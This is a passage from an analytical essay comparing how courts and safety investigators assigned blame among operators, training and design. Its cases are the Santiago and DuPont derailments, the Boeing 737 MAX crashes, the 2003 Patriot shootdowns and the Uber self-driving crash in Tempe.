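None of this shows that the commission got its facts wrong. It learned of the lead driver's warning in January 2014 and published it, though the warning embarrassed Renfe. But an investigator who works alongside the railway's managers may find it easier to recommend a change to them than to list the lack of it as a cause of the accident.

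### The trial and the appeal

In July 2024, a criminal court in Santiago convicted the driver, Francisco Garzón, and Andrés Cortabitarte, who had been Adif's director of traffic safety when the line opened. Cortabitarte had signed the line's safety certificate and later authorised the trains to run without ERTMS. Bustos reports that Adif at first allowed this for a month, but the system stayed off for more than a year, until the derailment.

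The court convicted Garzón for failing to slow down. The case against Cortabitarte was that nobody had assessed the risk of relying on the driver to slow down at that curve. By convicting him as well, the court in effect rejected the idea that a driver's duty to know the line relieves the railway of its own duty to protect the train.

On 23 January 2026, the provincial court in A Coruña upheld Garzón's sentence of two and a half years for gross negligence and acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one.

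- **No rule required the study.** In 2011, neither Spanish nor EU law obliged Adif to carry out an additional risk assessment. Under the rules of the time, the driver could carry the remaining risk.
- **The causal link was uncertain.** Spanish criminal law requires near-certainty that the missing study would have led to working ERTMS and so prevented the driver's error.
- **Judges must avoid hindsight.** The court had to assess the decision using what people knew in 2011, before the accident.

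The majority therefore accepted that, in law, a driver's knowledge of the line could substitute for a technical safeguard. Their judgement concerned what the rules required in 2011 and doesn't mean that the arrangement was safe. The commission's recommendations give the majority some support, since investigators seldom recommend a risk assessment that is already compulsory, although they do sometimes repeat a rule that people have ignored.

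In a long dissent, Judge Marta Canales Gantes held that European railway standards already required a risk assessment before the line opened. She wrote that omitting it placed the whole burden on the driver and made the railway less safe, and that Cortabitarte had signed the certificate without checking that the line complied.

The hardest question is what the study would have changed. Bustos quotes two experts from Cédex, a public engineering research centre, who said that switching off ERTMS had multiplied the risk a millionfold, and that the system would have stopped the train in time. This is hard to reconcile with the official report, because the trackside part of ERTMS ended 4.2 km before the curve. Restoring the on-board equipment alone would not have protected the train at the curve. But the handover to ASFA would have come about half a minute into the phone call, shortly before the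 driver's usual braking point, and might have reminded him where he was. Another expert claimed, more plausibly, that the accident would not have happened if ERTMS had been live as far as kilometre 88, which is beyond the curve.

According to Bustos, the ruling is final because the case predates a 2015 reform that allowed some judgments of this kind to be appealed to the Supreme Court. Renfe and its insurer still face more than €22 million in compensation. The ruling angered many drivers because it left one of their colleagues as the only person criminally responsible.

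### The derailment at DuPont

On 18 December 2017, Amtrak, the US passenger railway, ran its first regular train over the Point Defiance Bypass, a rebuilt 14.5-mile route near Tacoma in Washington State. The bypass was the last of 20 projects that together cut ten minutes from the journey between Seattle and Portland. At 7:34 am, train 501 entered a curve near DuPont at 78 mph (126 km/h), where the limit was 30 mph (48 km/h). It derailed from a bridge, and several coaches fell onto a motorway. Three passengers died and 65 other people were injured, eight of them in road vehicles.

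The NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019) describes the engineer's experience and training. He had worked for Amtrak since 2004 and had been an engineer since 2013, and his supervisors thought him competent and conscientious. He rode over the new route as an observer between seven and ten times, at night, with up to seven trainees in the cab. He then drove it three times under supervision, also at night. Only one of those runs was southbound, the direction the train was traveling when it derailed.

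Two days before the accident, he scored 100% on a 12-question written test that asked for the speed limit at this curve. On the morning of the trip, a trainer phoned him about the new route, including the curve, and suggested that he slow down early. He told investigators that he had been planning for the curve: "It wasn't like I forgot it was there."

The locomotive, a Siemens Charger, was also new to him. He had taken a class on it that summer, but the class included no driving, and he had driven it on only some of his qualifying runs. Mechanics were still fixing a fault on the morning of the accident, so he had about a minute to get used to the cab before leaving.

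He planned to start braking at a signal at milepost 18.8, a mile before the curve. He looked for the milepost 18 sign but missed it. He then missed the sign at the signal, which was hard to make out against a silver equipment cabinet. An official warning sign stood two miles before the curve, but he gave it little attention because its position suited freight trains, which take longer to stop.

Just over half a mile from the curve, the train reached 82 mph and set off an overspeed alarm. The alarm was for the locomotive's own speed limit, not the curve's. The engineer had never heard it on this type of locomotive, and he spent most of the next 20 seconds studying the screens to work out what it meant. When he looked up and saw the signal at the curve, he mistook it for the one a mile back where he had meant to brake. He had braked slightly when the alarm sounded, but he never used the emergency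 brake. If he had braked at the moderate 0.5 m/s² assumed in the earlier examples, starting when the alarm sounded, the train would have slowed to about 50 mph by the curve.

The unfamiliar alarm distracted him, much as the phone call had distracted the Spanish driver. He too knew the speed limit but was wrong about where he was. The written test covered the limit but not how he would recognise the approach to the curve from the cab, so it could not have revealed this weakness. On routes he knew well, he used bridges and buildings as landmarks, but he had not had time to choose any on this one.

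### The risk assessment and the probable cause

The bypass belonged to Sound Transit, a regional transport authority that, unlike Adif, had formally studied the danger. Its 2015 hazard analysis listed a derailment caused by excessive speed on a curve and rated the initial risk "unacceptable". The analysis relied on positive train control, the American form of automatic train protection, to reduce this risk. Even with the planned measures, it still rated the risk "undesirable", which required approval from senior managers.

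Sound Transit opened the line before positive train control was ready and did not update the analysis. Its records marked the hazard as "Completed Accepted". The only remaining protection was the timetable and standard procedures, even though Sound Transit's own safety plan ranked procedures and training as the weakest kind of safeguard. Amtrak supervisors had also noticed that the timetable required the conductor to remind the engineer by radio at other places with large speed reductions, but not at this curve. They planned to add the requirement in January, several weeks after passenger service began.

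In its formal statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited Sound Transit's "failure to provide an effective mitigation for the hazardous curve" while positive train control was missing. That failure allowed the engineer to enter the curve too fast because of his "inadequate training on the territory and inadequate training on the newer equipment". The Washington State Department of Transportation contributed by starting the service without assurance that the safety certification was complete. The Federal Railroad Administration, the regulator, contributed to the severity of the accident by allowing the use of coaches that did not meet its strength requirements.

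The Northwest News Network's *Deadly 2017 Amtrak wreck could have been prevented, feds conclude* quotes the board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, describing "failures up and down the line".

The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about train control. Positive train control is designed to prevent this kind of accident, but nobody can know whether two or three more southbound runs would have been enough to prevent it. There was also no record of how other engineers handled the curve in regular service, because the accident happened on the first day. It is also easier to see in hindsight that the training was too short. Before the accident, the engineer, his supervisor and a local union official had all considered it adequate, although the union official said that ideally it would have lasted twice as long.

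Still, the NTSB had specific reasons for its conclusion. The engineer had never faced the alarm that distracted him, and he had driven towards the curve only once. He was travelling before full daylight, so his night practice was relevant, but daytime runs might have helped him find landmarks. The NTSB recommended that Amtrak test engineers on landmarks, by day and by night, and let them practise with every alarm in a simulator before they drive unfamiliar equipment. It also recommended that Amtrak analyse the task systematically when designing its courses, because supervisors had used their own judgement to set the number of practice runs.

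### A court and a safety investigation

| | Santiago de Compostela | DuPont |
|---|---|---|
| Runs driven on the line before the accident | 59, in both directions | 3, one of them southbound |
| What took the driver's attention | A phone call about a later stop | An unfamiliar alarm |
| Risk study covering speed on curves | No specific study, according to Bustos | Made in 2015, never updated |
| Official cause | The driver's excessive speed | Sound Transit's failure to protect the curve, and inadequate training |
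| People convicted after the appeal | The driver | No criminal trial in the NTSB's account |

Part of the difference comes from the purpose of a criminal court. It decides whether particular people broke a legal duty they had at the time, and it needs very strong proof because it may send them to prison. Safety investigators look for changes that would prevent another accident. They can name an organisation as a cause without identifying a guilty person in it, and they can criticise a practice that was legal.

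The standard of proof matters a great deal when the alleged failure is an omission, as in Cortabitarte's case. To convict him, a court had to be almost certain of each step in a chain of events that never happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk study would have had a 90% chance of identifying the curve, that the finding would have had an 80% chance of leading to automatic braking there by July 2013, and that the equipment would have had a 95% chance of working.

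0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

A 68% chance of saving 80 lives is an excellent reason for an investigator to recommend the study. But a criminal court that accepted these figures would have to acquit, because 68% is well short of the near-certainty required to convict.

The DuPont derailment offers some evidence on whether a study would have led to automatic braking at the Spanish curve. Sound Transit studied its line, identified the danger and the right equipment, then opened the line without that equipment. Renfe's lead driver also identified the danger at the Spanish curve, and the result was more training. So the majority in A Coruña had good reason to doubt that a study would have led to automatic braking. The dissenting judge could fairly answer that a railway should not benefit in court from the likelihood that it would have ignored its own study.

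But the purpose of a court cannot explain why the Spanish commission's investigation named a driver who had broken the rules, while the NTSB's named a transit authority and a training programme. Both bodies work under rules that exclude blame. Spanish law says that the commission's work is not concerned with apportioning blame or responsibility, and the NTSB does not assign fault. US law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2017-1239* on the US derailment carries a similar notice.

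Some of that gap reflects the facts. It is hard to call a driver untrained after 59 runs, or to blame only carelessness when an engineer had made one run in the direction of the accident trip. But both accidents happened without automatic protection. The NTSB treated its absence as part of the cause, while the commission dealt with it only in its recommendations. The commission's position inside the ministry may have influenced its choice of how far to trace the causes. Companies took part in the American investigation too, with Amtrak, Sound Transit and the manufacturers as parties alongside two unions, but the board members reached the conclusions themselves.

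A prosecution can also leave investigators with less information. The Spanish driver was already answering a judge's questions with a defence lawyer beside him when the commission asked to interview him. He refused, so it had to rely on his court statements. In the first, he could not explain why he had failed to slow down, and he discussed the phone call only in the second, after it had become known. The American engineer told investigators which signs he had looked for, where he had planned to brake, and that he had mistaken one signal for another a mile away. Cab video showed where he was looking, but the NTSB needed his account to know about the mistake, and its recommendation about landmarks depends on that.

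## Accidents in which crews were supervising automation

In both derailments the driver was controlling the train, and no equipment intervened when he lost track of where he was. In the next three cases automation was doing the work, and the people on duty were supposed to notice its mistakes and take over. Software in an airliner pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, a missile system misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and a self-driving test car failed to brake for a pedestrian.

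### How the Boeing 737 MAX pushed its nose down

The 737 MAX, a version of Boeing's 737 airliner with larger engines, entered service in 2017. The engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

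According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It started when a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high enough reading, and each activation could move the stabiliser for about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. A real high angle of attack soon ends because the nose comes down, but a broken sensor can indicate one for the rest of the flight.

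A pilot who corrected too little each time would therefore leave the stabiliser further nose-down after each activation. The stabiliser setting runs from 0, fully nose-down, to 17, and on the Ethiopian flight described below a single activation took it from 4.6 to 2.1. If a pilot restored 1.5 units after each activation, the second activation would take the setting from 3.6 to 1.1, and the third from 2.6 to 0.1, almost fully nose-down.

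Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. The pilots then have to move it by turning a wheel by hand.

### Three crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20° too high. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). After several automatic nose-down movements, the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. He switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way using the hand wheel. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped them.

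After landing, the captain told an engineer about a warning light and about airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed. But the aircraft's log had no record of the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight, or of the use of the cutout switches.

Another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots corrected it each time without using the cutout switches. According to Indonesia's final report, the captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

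Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, while the right one read about 15°. Most of the times below come from the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

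| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:38:43 | The captain's control column starts shaking, a warning of a stall |
| About 05:40:00 | The flaps are up and the autopilot is off. MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cutout switches, and the captain agrees |
| 05:41:20 | A warning of excessive speed starts and continues to the end |
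| 05:41:54 | The first officer reports that the hand wheel isn't working |
| 05:43:21 | The motor is on again, and MCAS activates for the last time |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stop |

The first officer named the right remedy about 35 seconds after the first nose-down movement. By then the stabiliser was at 2.3 units and the speed was 332 knots, according to *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page by the BEA, the French agency that read the aircraft's recorders. The engines were still at take-off thrust. Air loads on the tail grow with the square of speed, so the trim wheel became too heavy to turn, and the captain had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level.

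About half a minute before impact, the crew apparently switched the motor back on. They made two very short nose-up corrections, and five seconds later MCAS started again.

The crews therefore had more than a few seconds, but how much more depended on what they did. The Lion Air captain kept the aircraft flying for minutes by trimming it after each activation. The Ethiopian crew could no longer turn the trim wheel by hand within about two minutes, because they cut off the motor before correcting the trim and let the speed build up.

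### What pilots had learned about the MAX

All three crews had flown older versions of the 737, and the MAX was a variant of that aircraft. The FAA required only computer-based differences training, which took a couple of hours at most and did not include a simulator session. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS.

The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that avoiding simulator training for the MAX was a commercial goal for Boeing. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more training and a harder certification. When Lion Air asked about simulator training in 2017, Boeing employees talked the airline out of it.

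In earlier versions of the 737, pulling back on the control column stopped electric trim that was pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling. Experienced pilots could no longer rely on pulling back to stop the stabiliser, and the differences course didn't tell them. A simulator session could have shown them, but only if the instructors knew about MCAS and the simulator reproduced it.

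Pilots already trained for a runaway stabiliser, in which the stabiliser keeps moving without a command, and Boeing expected them to recognise an MCAS fault as one. But MCAS stopped after about ten seconds and then began again, so it did not look like the continuous movement pilots had practised. The stabiliser wheel also turns by itself in normal flight, so its movement is a weak sign of a fault.

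After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told crews to leave the motor cut off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines sent this information to its pilots through an app called Logipad, but the BEA objected that the airline had no way to check whether pilots had read and understood it. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 1,417 of them in this type of aircraft, and the first officer had 361 hours in total, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 737 MAX 8 near Debre Zeit*. The airline could not have told from these hours that both men lacked practice with this fault. The first officer did remember the cutout switches, so reading about them may have helped.

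### The assumption that pilots would recognise the fault

Boeing had considered an unwanted MCAS activation when it designed the aircraft. It classified the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four categories, in which the crew has more work and less control but should keep the aircraft safe. The classification rested on assumptions about pilots, which FAA guidance allowed:

- they would readily recognise the fault from the moving wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column;
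- they could counter it without exceptional skill or strength;
- they would trim away the extra force immediately;
- they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

These assumptions also shaped the design. A fault that can destroy the aircraft requires much stronger protection than one that only makes the pilots busier. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct it quickly, the fault kept its "major" rating, and a single sensor met the requirement for that rating. If Boeing had expected a third of crews to fail, it would have needed a second sensor or some other safeguard.

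Boeing's pilots tested the fault in a simulator, but the engineers produced it by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a false sensor reading. In a real failure, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB criticised Boeing for never testing how these alerts together might affect what pilots noticed and did first. All three crews faced this combination of alerts, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

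Boeing had a warning from its own tests. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The Phnom Penh Post quotes messages from 2016 in which another Boeing pilot described MCAS as "running rampant" in a simulator. US prosecutors later charged him with fraud, alleging that he had misled the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

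The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions against every alert a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop validated methods for doing so. It also called for cockpit systems that help pilots see which action matters most when several alerts arrive at once. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The report therefore can't settle how well the two crews flew, though people on both sides of that argument have cited it.

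### How far the investigators blamed the pilots

Indonesia's final report on Lion Air Flight 610 lists nine contributing factors. It defines a factor as anything whose removal would have made the accident less likely or less serious (definition reproduced in World of Aviation). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, an article for Cranfield University, summarises the conclusion as saying that Boeing was the catalyst for a chain of events that also needed other failures.

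Several factors in the Lion Air crash concerned the aircraft's design. It was based on wrong assumptions about pilots, MCAS relied on one sensor, and Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert for disagreeing sensors. The manuals and training also lacked information about MCAS. The sensor was miscalibrated, Lion Air's engineers may not have tested it after fitting it, and the log was incomplete.

The last factor is the crew's performance. They had trouble with manual flying, checklists and communication, all weaknesses that instructors had noted in earlier training. The first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Soerjanto Tjahjono, who chaired the Indonesian committee, nevertheless told reporters that Lion Air's staff had done their jobs with the information they had, and that "everything points back to the manufacturer". That puts more of the blame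 on the manufacturer than his committee's list does. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) gives poor pilot training as a major contributor alongside the design faults.

The Ethiopian report blames MCAS alone. Its probable cause, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives quotes it, is repeated nose-down commands from a false sensor reading and an "unrecoverable activation system". The American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected to the rest. The BEA listed what the crew had failed to do before MCAS first activated:

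- They did not carry out the memorised procedure for a stall warning, which begins with disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle.
- The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the third attempt succeeded for 33 seconds.
- Neither pilot mentioned the alerts about airspeed and altitude, which the BEA thinks they never saw.
- Neither reduced thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating.

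The NTSB went further in its comments, saying the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the emergency with the procedures they already had. Both agencies thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian report pointed to an electrical defect.

The BEA's point about thrust is strong, because excessive speed made the hand wheel useless. But the automatic throttle had stayed at take-off power because the false sensor reading kept it from changing mode, and the same reading produced the stall warning that the pilots were struggling to understand. The pilots' omissions were real, but the fault had also created conditions that make omissions likely. The successful Lion Air flight supports both views, because its crew saved the aircraft but had three pilots in the cockpit and still needed several activations to find the answer.

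Both sides had some stake in the findings. The Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry, and the state owns the airline. One day before the report came out, the US Export-Import Bank completed $281 million in loan guarantees so that the airline could buy more MAX aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Boeing is an important American exporter, which could have made the NTSB gentler with it, though the agency's 2019 report was hardly gentle. France is home to Boeing's main competitor and had little reason to protect Boeing, so the BEA's agreement with the Americans carries some weight. The Ethiopian bureau left both agencies' final comments out of the report, though international rules allow a participating state to have its comments attached. AirInsight says the published text differed significantly from the draft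 the NTSB had seen.

### The retraining before the MAX flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. In November 2020 the FAA let it fly again with new software. MCAS now compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

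The FAA also required every MAX pilot to complete new ground training and a session in a full simulator. Pilots see MCAS activate, correct a runaway stabiliser with the hand wheel, and deal with a false sensor reading that sets off several alerts at once. The original course did not include this practice, and Boeing had not tested that combination of alerts.

The later safety record can't show how much the retraining contributed, because the software changed at the same time. The software change probably matters more for this fault, because pilots should now almost never encounter it. The training may be more valuable for other faults that set off many alerts at once.

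### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, control software and missile launchers. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to calculate an interception, so the software classifies each object on the radar and ranks it as a threat. In semi-automatic operation, a crew member decides whether to fire. In automatic operation, the system fires at a ballistic missile unless somebody stops it. Baum and Laux would call the first kind of human control a gate and the second a switch. Each kind failed once in 2003.

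On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British military inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft was descending towards the battery and did not answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

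On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the software reported a ballistic missile. According to John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who later studied the system, the battalion's control post ordered the launchers made ready, but nobody ordered a launch. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The person who gave the order to ready them may not have realised that it was the last human decision, and the time available afterwards hardly mattered.

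The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It considered the system a success against ballistic missiles, since all nine that it engaged were probably destroyed or stopped. It found three shortcomings:

- **Identification.** The coded query system performed badly, and the military had seen the problem in exercises.
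- **Connections.** Patriot units did not share enough information with other air defence systems to know what was flying around them.
- **Operation.** The procedures were largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, which is not what happened.

The board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, it would raise about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false, and a crew trained to trust the software would treat the false warnings like the real ones. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to match.

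The British inquiry into the launch at the Tornado considered the crew fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises had covered generic threats, not the particular threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. Some blamed the crews because a person approved the launch, but by the inquiry's account the crew largely did what the Army had taught them.

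The inquiry also partly supports the opposite complaint, that the design left the crew no chance. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been a poor choice if the object had been a missile aimed at them. Part of the crew's communications equipment was still in transit, and the inquiry thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. Better supervision of the software could not have fixed either problem.

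### Hawley's proposals for training supervisors

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley to look into what seemed to be uncritical trust in the automation and a lack of vigilance. Hawley worked at the Army Research Laboratory and had studied Patriot crews since the system's early years.

Hawley concluded that the Army had automated the crew's old job without preparing them for the new one. Crews practised drills, such as setting up the equipment and carrying out a standard engagement in a fixed order, and could pass their certification by repeating these. But to supervise the software, they had to know how it classified objects and where it tended to go wrong, and judge whether a warning made sense given what else was in the air. The Army also moved people between jobs so often that few became experts. He therefore thought that telling operators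 to be more vigilant would achieve little.

His main proposals were for the Army to rethink how it divides work between the software and the crew, so that people could exercise real control over engagements, and to train crews to a much higher level of expertise, using varied and realistic problems in which the software could be wrong. The instructors whom Pennings and colleagues interviewed recommended similarly varied training for pilots.

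Later reviews found that the second proposal had largely not been carried out. The Pentagon's operational test office examined a new version of the Patriot software in 2012 and 2013 and reported that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It had found the same in tests of the two previous versions. Hawley wrote in a 2017 essay for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, that the Army had put more effort into technical fixes than into the expertise of crews. He was assessing the response to his own advice, but the test office had independently reached a similar view on training.

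Nobody has shown that Hawley's training would have prevented either shootdown. His diagnosis fits the Tornado case well but the F/A-18 case less well, because the error there was about which mode the system was in. A better display or a separate launch command might have prevented that error more easily than years of training.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

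| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle again. It can no longer steer around her, and a built-in delay of one second begins |
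| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow down, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to respond to real emergencies. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, so the two systems would not interfere with each other.

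By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 43 mph (19.2 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its initial speed. Without the delay, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have been slightly too late to avoid the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

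Vasquez could see the road herself and did not need to wait for the alert. If she took 1.5 seconds to react, she had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact to avoid hitting her. But she was looking down for most of the last five or six seconds and looked up only about one second before impact. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. Her phone was streaming a television talent show, but her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to it and was reading work messages on another device.

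### Uber's supervision of its operators

Vasquez had taken a course of about three weeks in which Uber taught operators to take over from the car and told them not to use their phones. She knew the rule, so more teaching of the same kind would probably have done little. The job was difficult because people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens, and she was doing it alone.

Until a few months before the crash, Uber sent two people out in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded the car's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a screen in the car. A second operator might not have seen Herzberg, since watching for pedestrians had not been that person's main task. But a colleague's presence would probably have kept the operator from streaming a television show for long. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but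 supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

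At DuPont the board had listed the transit authority first among the causes. This difference is probably partly because the engineer was trying to do his job, whereas Vasquez broke a rule she knew. But in both cases an organization relied on one person's attention in place of a safeguard it knew how to provide. Uber's later practice supports this criticism. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay.

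In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. As in Spain, only the person closest to the event was convicted of a crime. The case for prosecuting her was stronger than the case against Garzón, because she looked away repeatedly over a whole trip, while he took one work call. But Uber had removed the colleague who might have stopped her, and it had the means to see what she was doing but did not use them.

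### Other crews that may have coped

Investigators usually examine flights and drives that ended badly, so there is much less evidence about crews who face the same faults and recover. On the Lion Air flight of 28 October, for example, the captain found the remedy and landed safely, but the log left out the two facts that would have helped the next crew most. Most people know about his flight only because the aircraft crashed a day later.

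The MAX is unusual because investigators identified every known flight with this fault. There were three, and two of the crews lost the aircraft. The table shows how likely at least two losses in three flights would be if a given share of all crews would cope.

| Share of crews that would cope | Chance that at least two of three fail |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |

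Boeing's assumption that practically every crew would cope looks very unlikely. But three flights are too few to show whether the fault would defeat one crew in five or half of them, and those two rates would support quite different conclusions about the two crews that crashed. The calculation also treats the crews as a random sample, though two of them worked for the same airline and the Ethiopian crew had the benefit of the FAA's directive.

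The Defense Science Board could say only that there were millions of opportunities for a Patriot unit to misidentify a friendly aircraft. It did not publish how often the software raised a false alarm and the crew held fire. If crews held fire in five false alarms, the two shootdowns suggest that they were weak supervisors, but if they did so in 500, they were mostly good ones, and the software needed attention more urgently than the training did.

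After the Tempe crash, The New York Times reported that Uber had been struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, so operators must have corrected the cars many times. The NTSB counted 37 crashes involving Uber's cars in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In most of them, another vehicle hit the test car. But an intervention can be anything from a nervous tap on the brake to a narrow escape. The figures don't show how many operators had a pedestrian step in front of the car while the software was undecided, or how many of those operators were watching the road.

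## Studies of how blame is shared between operators, training and design

After the derailment in Spain and the test-car crash in Tempe, the courts convicted only the person nearest to the accident. Two cases are too few to tell whether that is typical. Researchers have looked for a pattern by counting the causes listed in many accident reports and by asking volunteers to assign blame for invented accidents. The results of both methods depend heavily on how someone reduces a chain of events to a short list of causes.

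### How investigators turn events into causes

Investigators usually find many events that would have prevented an accident if they had gone differently. The NTSB divides them into a probable cause and contributing factors. The board's members vote on the wording, and they don't always agree. In August 2006, a Comair regional jet took off before dawn from a runway that was too short for it, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The board named the pilots' failure to notice that they were on the wrong runway as the primary cause. Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007) reports that board member Deborah Hersman thought nine more errors should be listed as contributing factors, including a tired controller, an understaffed tower and outdated airport charts. Her disagreement was more about which facts to list than about whether they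 were true.

Classification schemes try to make this choice less arbitrary. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. It sends the investigator through four levels:

- **Unsafe acts**, meaning the operator's own errors and violations.
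- **Preconditions**, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or confusing equipment.
- **Unsafe supervision**, which includes inadequate training and bad scheduling.
- **Organisational influences**, such as budgets, policies and attitudes to safety.

HFACS makes it harder to overlook the upper levels of an organisation, but critics object that it only moves the blame upwards. They argue that the label "inadequate training" doesn't explain why a course was poor, just as "pilot error" doesn't explain why a pilot made a mistake.

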